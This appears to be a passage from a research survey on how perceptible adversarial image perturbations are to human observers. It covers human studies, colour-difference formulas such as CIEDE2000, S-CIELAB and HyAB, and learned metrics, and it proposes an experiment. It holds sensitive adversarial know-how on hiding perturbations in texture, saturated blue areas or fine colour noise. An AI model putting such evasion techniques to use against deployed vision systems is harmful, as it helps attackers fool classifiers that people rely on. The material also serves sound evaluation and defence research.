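In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to judge 50 photographs each, one at a time. The photographs showed ten birds in five versions, one unaltered and four altered with L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes. They noticed the changes in most images at 4/255 and in over 80% at 8/255.

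These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers showed people examples of altered images beforehand, four in five of the test images were altered, and people saw the same bird five times, so they could compare versions from memory. The paper plots how often people flagged clean images but does not give the numbers, so d′ cannot be calculated exactly.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports lower accuracy at the same budget. Volunteers had to identify altered photographs of faces in a task with three choices, where guessing gives 33%. They were right 88.3% of the time at 16/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 35% at the smallest budget. The people who flagged only 42% of single images at a budget of 16 saw a different attack on different pictures, so an L∞ budget alone does not predict how often people will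 notice a change.

These results are an even poorer guide to how visible colour attacks are. In Zhao and colleagues' targeted experiment, PerC-AL's largest change averaged slightly above the 16/255 budget, but most of its changes were far smaller. An L∞ attack can change nearly every pixel value by its full budget. PerC-AL's changes could therefore be far less visible than those that people detected 88.3% of the time.

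### Hiding changes in texture

One of the earlier visibility studies tested texture instead of colour. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) modified a repeated gradient sign attack so that it changed only the busy parts of a picture. They measured busyness by entropy, which is low in a plain sky but high where the grey values around a pixel vary unpredictably, as in a hedge.

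Thirty-five people viewed 240 pairs of images in random order, for five seconds each. Each of 80 photographs appeared once beside an identical copy, once beside a version from the ordinary attack and once beside a version from the entropy-based attack. For both attacks, Inception v3 gave the wrong label a probability of about 99% on every altered image. People judged images from the entropy-based attack identical to the originals far more often than those from the ordinary attack, and the difference was very large compared with the variation between people.

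The entropy-based attack was much better hidden, but people in Göpfert and colleagues' test still called its images identical to the originals significantly less often than they did truly identical pairs. This contradicts the paper's statement that people did not perceive these images as different from the originals.

Later work on adversarial patches, which confine the change to one part of the image, supports the same conclusion. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) choose a textured spot that also matters to the classifier and change its pixels in a way meant to preserve their base colour. They showed 20 pairs of images, one clean and one altered, to 28 people with a background in machine learning, who could answer "left is adversarial", "right is adversarial", "both clean" or "both adversarial". People identified 4.2% of the IAP images, compared with 94.5% of those from an ordinary patch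 attack with an L∞ budget of 16/255.

People might score higher than 4.2% if they had to choose, because unsure observers could answer "both clean" instead of guessing. The obvious patches in half the pairs may also have taught people to expect obvious changes. Even so, the difference between the two attacks is too large for these effects to explain. IAP mostly changes brightness, to which people are more sensitive than they are to colour, so its success suggests that the location of a change, which CIEDE2000 ignores, can matter as much as whether it alters brightness or colour.

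### Ratings of six unrestricted attacks

Fazlija and colleagues tested six unrestricted attacks, which have no Lp limit on pixel changes. Three work in colour space, and three use diffusion models to regenerate the picture. A different group of people judged each attack. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

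Before starting, people had to pass the colour-vision check and pick the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs. The study included six more images to check their attention. Of the 599 people invited, 346 provided usable answers. The first three groups had 61 to 74 members. The researchers repeatedly drew random subsets from these groups and found that 50 people were enough for stable averages, so they used 50 in each remaining group.

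| Attack | Method | Success against the classifier | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colourization model | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Gives objects colours from a set of real scenes | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
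| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

An attack counted as imperceptible only if its gap was reliably between −0.2 and +0.2, and none met this requirement. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that people can see a change, but even the smallest gap was more than five times the limit.

Ratings of real photographs were lowest in the AdvPP and ACA groups, probably because the less obvious changes made people suspicious of every image. A rating for altered images therefore means little without the rating that the same people gave to real ones.

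People rated cAdv's images as almost certainly modified, although workers in the 2019 study chose them as the realistic option 47.6% of the time. The two studies used different tasks, and the sizes of the changes probably differed too. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 4/255, which may have forced every attack to alter the picture more. They also suggest that researchers may pick flattering examples for their papers.

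SCOOTER is the most careful of these studies, although it could not control participants' screens and their median age was only 29. It shows that working in a colour space does not make an attack invisible. It provides much less evidence about CIEDE2000, because none of the six attacks limits a colour difference, and a hue shift across a whole photograph can have a very large ΔE00.

### A test of CIEDE2000 against the L2 norm

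No published study appears to have tested whether people notice the changes made by an attack that minimizes CIEDE2000. Zhao and colleagues relied on C2 and example images, while Rony and colleagues relied on the rule of thumb for ΔE00.

The nearest evidence comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who compared the strength of several attacks with how often people noticed the changes. The attacks included L2 attacks and ReColorAdv, which applies the same colour transformation to every pixel. They report about 1,000 judgments for each of seven attacks at each of three strengths, but their stated total of 14,000 implies about 670. People said that only 4.1% of identical pairs were different. Among the five established attacks, the L2 attack was the strongest relative to its visibility, ahead of ReColorAdv. They tested each attack against a classifier trained to resist that attack, so the ranking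 partly reflects how well the training worked. ReColorAdv is also a poor stand-in for PerC-AL, which can change each pixel separately.

A direct test should change only the distance measure. ALMA, the attack by Rony and colleagues, can minimize either the L2 norm or CIEDE2000 with the same search method, so neither version would have the advantage of a better search. The experiment would compare the two versions at the same success rate and measure how visible their changes are to people.

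The researchers would do better to match the two versions by the share of images that still fool the classifier after JPEG compression at a fixed quality. White-box success is a worse basis because both versions would fool an ordinary classifier almost every time with changes too small to see. Using a separate set of photographs, the researchers would raise each version's confidence margin until both reached the same share, such as 80%. They would do this separately for each type of photograph, since a grey scene may need larger changes than a colourful one.

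They would sort the photographs by saturation, using average CIELAB chroma, and by texture, using the variation in lightness around each pixel. If CIEDE2000 works as intended, the results should follow this pattern:

| | Smooth | Textured |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated | CIEDE2000 version clearly harder to see | Small difference, because texture hides both |
| Muted | Little difference, with both fairly visible | Little difference |

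An average over all photographs could hide the formula's large advantage in one group of photographs. It could also exaggerate the formula's value if the test set contained many flowers and few overcast skies.

Observers would see the original image above two copies, one of them altered, and have up to ten seconds to pick the altered one. The test should use calibrated sRGB screens at a fixed viewing distance, with one image pixel per screen pixel. It should also check observers for blue-yellow as well as red-green colour vision deficiencies. A few trials with obvious changes would show whether observers were paying attention.

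Sixty people and 160 photographs, 40 of each type, would be enough. Each person would see every photograph once, half of them altered by one version of the attack and half by the other, with the halves swapped for a second group among the sixty. This gives 1,200 judgments for each version and type of photograph. If the judgments were independent, about 325 would be needed to detect a fall in correct choices from 75% to 65% four times out of five. The extra judgments allow for differences between people and between photographs, which the analysis should model explicitly.

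The same data could test whether a perturbation is practically invisible. Pure guessing gives 50% correct choices, so the researchers might require a rate reliably below 55%. Showing this would take about 620 independent judgments if people were guessing. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Fazlija and colleagues estimate that an online study of one attack with 50 people costs about £215. A laboratory study would cost more, but an online one could at least show whether the predicted advantage in smooth, saturated photographs is large enough to be seen on ordinary screens.

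## Where colour formulas and human judgment part

An attack uses CIEDE2000 outside its reference conditions, on single pixels of a photograph that people may view on any screen. It also searches for changes for which the formula gives a small difference. The use on single pixels, the unknown screen and the search can each make the computed difference wrong in a different way.

### Patterns too fine to see

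CIEDE2000 compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the original, but the eye blurs neighbouring pixels together, especially when they differ only in colour. Suppose an attack changes the blue channel of a mid-grey wall by two levels, either raising it everywhere or raising and lowering it in alternate pixels, in a chequerboard pattern. Every pixel differs from the original by about 1.2 in both versions, so C2 is almost the same. But on a screen with quarter-millimetre pixels, viewed from 60 centimetres, the chequerboard repeats about 21 times per degree of the visual field along each row, which is too fine for people to tell the bluer pixels from the yellower ones. They see the chequerboard as grey, while the uniform change gives the wall a slight blue tint.

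S-CIELAB, which Zhang and Wandell introduced in 1997, adds the missing blur:

1. Split each image into a light-dark channel, a red-green channel and a blue-yellow channel.
2. Blur each channel about as much as the eye does, with more blur for the two colour channels.
3. Convert the blurred images to CIELAB and calculate the colour difference at each pixel.

If F stands for the blur, the difference at pixel i is

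dᵢ = ΔE((Fx)ᵢ, (Fx′)ᵢ)

In each channel, the blurred value at pixel i is a weighted average of the values around it, Σⱼ k(i − j) xⱼ, where the weights k add up to 1. ΔE can be ΔE76 or CIEDE2000. On the grey wall, the raised and lowered blue values cancel in the average, so the chequerboard's difference is near zero. The uniform change keeps its difference of 1.2 because averaging equal values doesn't change them.

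The right amount of blur depends on how large a pixel appears to the viewer. Someone who enlarges the picture four times sees about five repeats per degree, and the chequerboard may become visible. An attack that limits S-CIELAB for a viewing distance of 60 centimetres doesn't account for that viewer. It would also favour very fine colour noise, the kind that JPEG's chroma subsampling removes.

### Texture as cover

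People also overlook changes in busy areas of an image, an effect called masking. S-CIELAB does not model it, because it applies the same blur to a hedge as to a clear sky.

In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) present an attack that hides a chosen object in a photograph from AI models that describe images. The changes are easier to see in flat areas than in textured ones. Against one model, the attack's average structural similarity was 0.64 with an L∞ budget of 51 levels and 0.86 with no budget. They suggest that the right budget depends on the texture of each region, so a single high budget for every pixel can make the changes more visible than having no budget.

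Zhao and colleagues added a texture weight to PerC-AL. They measure the standard deviation σ of the pixel values in each 3 × 3 square, clip the highest 5% of these values, and rescale the rest to between 0 and 1. The attack then minimizes

C2 = ‖(1 − σ) · ΔE00(x, x′)‖₂

A colour difference of 1 counts as 0.95 in a patch of sky with σ = 0.05, but only 0.2 in a hedge with σ = 0.8.

The rescaling creates two problems. If it uses each image's own maximum, the faint grain of a plaster wall can get the highest σ in a picture that contains nothing busier. And if clipping sets the top 5% of values to a common maximum, they all get σ = 1 and a weight of zero, so the attack could change about one value in twenty without increasing C2. Using a fixed scale for all images and capping σ at, say, 0.8 would avoid both problems.

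Bassett and colleagues use texture to set a hard limit instead of a weight:

‖δᵢ‖ ≤ α wᵢ

Here δᵢ is the change to pixel i in CIELAB, and wᵢ is the strength of the edge there, from 0 to 1, measured by a Sobel filter. With α = 2, a pixel in a flat sky (w = 0) cannot change, and one on a strong edge can change by up to 2 units. The attack's success rate on 100 photographs fell only from 100% to 91%, both when it aimed for any wrong label and when it aimed for a chosen one. In a picture of a submarine, the sum of all the RGB changes fell by 38%, but their L2 norm barely changed (from 3.83 to 3.77). The attack made larger changes to fewer pixels, mostly in the rough water. Bassett and colleagues could see traces of the attack near the horizon in every version of this picture except the one with edge weights.

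Edge strength is an imperfect guide to masking. A mast against the sky has a strong edge, but a coloured fringe along it would be easier to see than the same change in grass. The entropy measure that Göpfert and colleagues used suits this case better because it is based on how unpredictable the values are instead of on edge strength.

Another option is to estimate a visibility threshold for each pixel. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, take a model from image compression:

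JND = TM + LA − 0.3 × min(TM, LA)

TM is the change that texture can hide, and LA is the change that local brightness can hide. The last term corrects for their overlap. If TM is 10 levels and LA is 4, the threshold is 10 + 4 − 1.2 = 12.8 levels. At each step, the attack moves every pixel in the direction of the gradient's sign, by an amount proportional to that pixel's threshold. A related version that works on spatial frequencies raised the average success rate by more than 10% at comparable image quality.

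This model calculates one threshold from a greyscale copy and uses it for red, green and blue alike, so it discards the colour information that CIEDE2000 provides. The two could be combined by dividing each pixel's colour difference by a local threshold tᵢ:

√[(ΔE00,₁/t₁)² + (ΔE00,₂/t₂)² + … + (ΔE00,ₙ/tₙ)²]

The threshold would be lower in a sky than in a hedge. Someone would have to measure these thresholds by showing people colour noise on different textures, since the compression model gives thresholds in grey levels.

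### Large colour differences

CIEDE2000 is meant for differences of up to 5 CIELAB units. In *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, Bujack and colleagues (2022) found that people judge a large difference to be smaller than the sum of the small steps between the same two colours.

This hardly matters for a perturbation made up of tiny changes, but it matters more for a printed patch on a traffic sign or a few strongly altered pixels in an otherwise faint perturbation. C2 squares each difference, so one pixel that differs by 10 counts as much as 100 pixels that differ by 1. If the perceived difference grew only as the 0.7 power of the computed one (a figure chosen for illustration), that pixel would count as much as about 25 pixels that differ by 1. C2 may therefore be too strict about isolated large changes.

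Abasi, Amani Tehran and Fairchild (2020) proposed a formula for such cases in *Distance metrics for very large color differences*. HyAB adds the lightness difference to the colour difference instead of combining them under one root:

HyAB = |ΔL*| + √(Δa*² + Δb*²)

For a difference of 3 in lightness and 4 in colour, ΔE76 is 5 and HyAB is 7. HyAB predicts very large differences better than either ΔE76 or CIEDE2000. It corrects the balance between lightness and colour, but doubling every coordinate difference still doubles HyAB, so it does not reproduce the effect that Bujack and colleagues found. That would take a further step, such as raising the result to a power below 1. HyAB suits a limit on patches or recoloured objects, but it has no clear advantage for changes near the threshold of visibility.

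### Screens, rooms and observers

The same file can show different colours on different screens. Many phones and monitors can display colours more saturated than any in sRGB. If such a screen treats sRGB values as coordinates in the wider P3 colour range, the saturated green (15, 240, 15) becomes more vivid, and so does any noise in it. Raising the green's blue value by 15 levels gives a ΔE00 of 0.48 on an sRGB screen but about 0.8 on the wide-range one. An attacker could calculate the colour difference for several likely screens and limit the largest. An embedded colour profile also helps if the viewer's software uses it.

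CIEDE2000 is also unreliable at brightness levels below 1 candela per square metre, and its developers did not verify it above 100, although many screens are much brighter. In 2019 the International Telecommunication Union introduced a measure called ΔE-ITP for television with high brightness and a wide range of colours. It is a scaled straight-line distance in another colour space, and a value of 1 means the difference may be just noticeable.

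Night scenes show how much the surroundings matter. Changing a black pixel to (17, 17, 17) raises its lightness by 5.1, but ΔE00 is only 3.0, because the formula's lightness weight assumes a mid-grey background. Crispening is strongest near the background's own lightness, so in a mostly black photograph the change could look larger than 3.0 suggests. The brightness term that Wang, Feng and colleagues use has the opposite tendency. For dark areas it is

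LA = 17 × (1 − √(b/127))

where b is the average grey level around the pixel. At black this gives 17 levels, so the model puts the same change right at the threshold of visibility. Either could be right. Reflections on a phone in a bright room may hide the change, and a good screen in a dark room may reveal it. One could replace the fixed lightness of 50 in the CIEDE2000 weight with the average lightness around each pixel, but this would depart from the standard and need its own tests with people.

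Observers differ as well, even in a laboratory. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Perceptual Color Differences of Smartphone Photographs*, had 20 people with normal colour vision rate the same pairs of photographs. They repeatedly split the observers into two random groups of ten and compared the groups' average ratings. The mean rank correlation was 0.864, where 1 means both groups ranked the pairs identically and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. Individuals presumably differ more than these averages. A limit based on the average observer's threshold could leave a change visible to many people with sharper colour vision, so an attacker who wants to fool nearly everyone needs to use a sensitive observer's threshold.

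### Predicting ratings of photographs

The ratings come from SPCD, a collection of 15,335 images of 1,000 scenes, from which Wang, Xu and colleagues drew 30,000 pairs. About 10,000 pairs combine pictures from two different phones and are slightly misaligned as a result. The other 20,000 are perfectly aligned and differ through photo editing, phone filters or a wrong colour profile. The observers sat one metre from calibrated monitors in a dark room and rated each pair against five pairs of greys with known differences. The work took four months and produced 600,000 ratings. The most common perceived difference was about 3.5 CIELAB units, within the range CIEDE2000 is meant for.

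The team also trained CD-Net, a small neural network with about 14,500 parameters. It converts each image into 12 channels, using both the individual pixels and the 11 × 11 squares around them, then calculates a distance at each pixel and averages the results. They tested it on scenes not used in training.

The table gives rank correlations with human ratings. The last column covers three kinds of distortion from TID2013, an older image-quality dataset: quantization noise, reduction to a few colours with dithering, and colour fringes. FLIP estimates the difference a viewer would notice when flipping between two images.

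| Measure | SPCD, aligned | SPCD, misaligned | SPCD, all | TID2013 distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔE76 | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.666 | 0.714 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.821 | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| HyAB | 0.770 | 0.580 | 0.668 | – |
| S-CIELAB | 0.819 | 0.522 | 0.657 | 0.764 |
| Structural similarity | 0.549 | 0.044 | 0.324 | 0.776 |
| LPIPS | 0.683 | 0.239 | 0.439 | 0.842 |
| FLIP | 0.715 | 0.640 | 0.663 | 0.882 |
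| CD-Net | 0.870 | 0.776 | 0.842 | 0.813 |

CIEDE2000 does fairly well on the aligned pairs, which mostly have broad changes such as a warmer white balance. It does worst of these measures, slightly behind even ΔE76, on the TID2013 distortions, which are closer to adversarial noise because they consist largely of fine detail. LPIPS and structural similarity do poorly on changes of tone, which people may not regard as damage, and much better on the distortions. The filtering in S-CIELAB also helps only with the distortions, since blurring leaves a broad colour shift largely intact. CIEDE2000's good result on edited photographs is therefore weak support for using it to limit adversarial noise.

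Much of CD-Net's advantage on SPCD comes from using neighbouring pixels. A version that processed each pixel separately had a correlation of 0.769, compared with 0.842 for the full network. The pixel-by-pixel version still beat CIEDE2000, probably because Wang, Xu and colleagues had fitted that version to ratings of similar photographs. CIEDE2000 is still better on the uniform colour patches used to develop it. Its STRESS, a percentage measure of disagreement with observers, is 29.0 on those patches, compared with 38.9 for CD-Net and 45.2 for ΔE76.

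Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Deep Color Difference Metric for Photographic Images*, raised the correlation on SPCD further with a network called CD-Flow, which reached 0.904 on aligned pairs, 0.794 on misaligned pairs and 0.865 overall. For LPIPS on all the pairs, they report 0.490 and Wang, Xu and colleagues report 0.439, so small differences between the two papers' results mean little.

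Chen and colleagues designed CD-Flow to tolerate small shifts between the images being compared, as people do. A limit based on it might allow the slightly shifted images that Lp norms and CIEDE2000 both rule out. That would match human judgment better, but it would also give an attacker another way to cause errors.

### Fifteen measures against one set of ratings

Photographs from phones contain no adversarial changes. Fazlija and colleagues asked people to rate how real adversarially altered images looked. They compared these ratings with 15 full-reference metrics, including LPIPS, structural similarity and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, but not CIEDE2000. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between the ratings and each metric's scores.

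The ratings per image in the table are estimates based on the number of participants, who each rated 50 altered images. TOPIQ and PieAPP are neural networks trained to predict image quality or visible differences.

| Attack | Ratings per image | Best metric | Its correlation | TOPIQ | Lowest correlation of any metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 8.8 | TOPIQ | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.071 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP | 0.169 | −0.057 | −0.087 |
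| NCF | 1.7 | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.149 | 0.127 | 0.029 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | TOPIQ | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.005 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ | 0.097 | 0.097 | −0.156 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.039 |

No metric correlated reliably with the ratings across all six attacks. TOPIQ was the most consistent, but its correlation was slightly negative for cAdv. Structural similarity had the lowest correlation of all for SemAdv, which shifts hue and saturation.

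Averages of two or three ratings are noisy, which lowers every correlation. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because AdvPP had the most ratings per image and its best correlation was still the lowest. A better explanation is that full-reference metrics compare an image with its original, while the participants judged each image on its own. The low correlations are therefore stronger evidence against using these metrics to show that an image is unsuspicious than against using them to show that it is indistinguishable from the original.

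The same objection would apply to CIEDE2000. Fazlija and colleagues published their images and ratings, so anyone could add CIEDE2000 to the comparison with little effort. Side-by-side ratings of the same images would be more informative.

They also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, in place of the participants. It rated 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks as modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. It was therefore least useful for the two diffusion attacks that people also found hardest to spot.

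### What happens when an attack minimizes the measure

A colour-difference formula that agrees well with people on average may still be unreliable when an attack minimizes it. Suppose a formula is accurate for 99% of possible changes but gives the other 1% only a fifth of their true visibility. Its correlation with human ratings would barely drop, but an attack that minimizes the formula's value would tend to choose changes from that 1%.

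Wang, Xu and colleagues compared CD-Net with four larger neural networks that they had trained on the same ratings. The best of the four, a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, had a correlation of 0.889 on all the SPCD pairs, higher than either CD-Net or CD-Flow. They then took a photograph as the target, started from random noise or a copy with altered tones, and changed the pixels step by step to lower the predicted difference from the target. With every network, the predicted difference fell far below 2.3, a common estimate of the just-noticeable difference. The search using CD-Net recovered the target, but the searches using the other four networks produced badly distorted images that looked completely different from it.

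The ResNet-18 matched human judgments of ordinary pairs better than CD-Net did, but failed much worse under optimization. CD-Net's success is encouraging, though the search only had to approach the target. An attack also pushes the image towards a wrong label, which could expose weaknesses that this search missed.

CD-Flow uses a reversible transformation, which guarantees that the distance between two different images is never zero, but it can still be very small. When Chen and colleagues trained the network on the ratings alone, some of its scaling factors fell close to zero, so certain changes to an image barely affected the distance. They added a second training objective to prevent this.

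CIEDE2000 cannot fail as badly as the four networks did, because it gives a difference of zero only for identical colours. A search that drove C2 to zero would have to return the original photograph. The formula can still misjudge the size of a difference, and this matters most where it allows the largest RGB changes. Near the pure blue of an ordinary screen, it tends to underestimate differences and also allows some of the largest RGB changes, such as adding 51 levels of red to pure blue. In a picture with a deep blue flag or a stage light, an attack would therefore make large changes to the blue area, where the formula underestimates them. Nobody has measured how much this affects PerC-AL or ALMA.

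### Structural similarity, LPIPS and visibility models as limits

Using another measure instead of CIEDE2000 avoids its weaknesses but introduces others. Structural similarity usually compares greyscale copies of the two images. Pure blue and a dark grey can have nearly the same grey value, so an attack limited by this measure could turn a blue shirt grey with almost no increase in the measured difference. Calculating structural similarity separately for each colour channel would detect the change, but it means measuring colour in RGB again.

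LPIPS accounts for patterns and texture, and it did well on the TID2013 distortions. But it relies on a neural network's features, and changes that barely affect those features may still be visible. The results for the four colour-difference networks suggest that LPIPS could have a similar weakness, although Wang, Xu and colleagues did not test it in the same way. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues use LPIPS and structural similarity more cautiously, as independent scores calculated after the attack has finished.

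Visibility models try to represent the stages of human vision directly. ColorVideoVDP, which Mantiuk and colleagues published in 2024, takes the screen's size and brightness and the viewing distance as inputs. It models how sensitivity to light and colour depends on the fineness of a pattern, and how texture masks changes. It covers several effects that CIEDE2000 leaves out, and it has usable gradients, so an attack could minimize it. It was not among the 15 metrics that Fazlija and colleagues compared, and it is newer than the SPCD comparison. Its predictions hold only for the viewing conditions that the attacker enters, so a limit calculated for a monitor at 60 centimetres may not hold for someone who zooms in on a phone.

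An attack could limit several measures at once:

max(C2/t₁, LPIPS/t₂, S-CIELAB/t₃) ≤ 1

Each t is the highest acceptable value of that measure. A visible change would then pass only if all three measures scored it too low. Colour differences would catch the grey shirt, for example, and LPIPS might catch a pattern that C2 underrates in a smooth area. The combination still depends on its thresholds, which would have to come from observers, and all three measures may underrate the same change.

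A more thorough fix is to train the measure on images whose visible changes it scores too low. Researchers would run an attack against the current measure, ask people to compare the results with the originals, add those ratings to the training data, and repeat until the attack no longer produced visible changes with low scores. Neither SPCD nor the colour-patch data behind CIEDE2000 contains such images. Each round would need new human ratings, because the next attack would exploit whatever errors remained.
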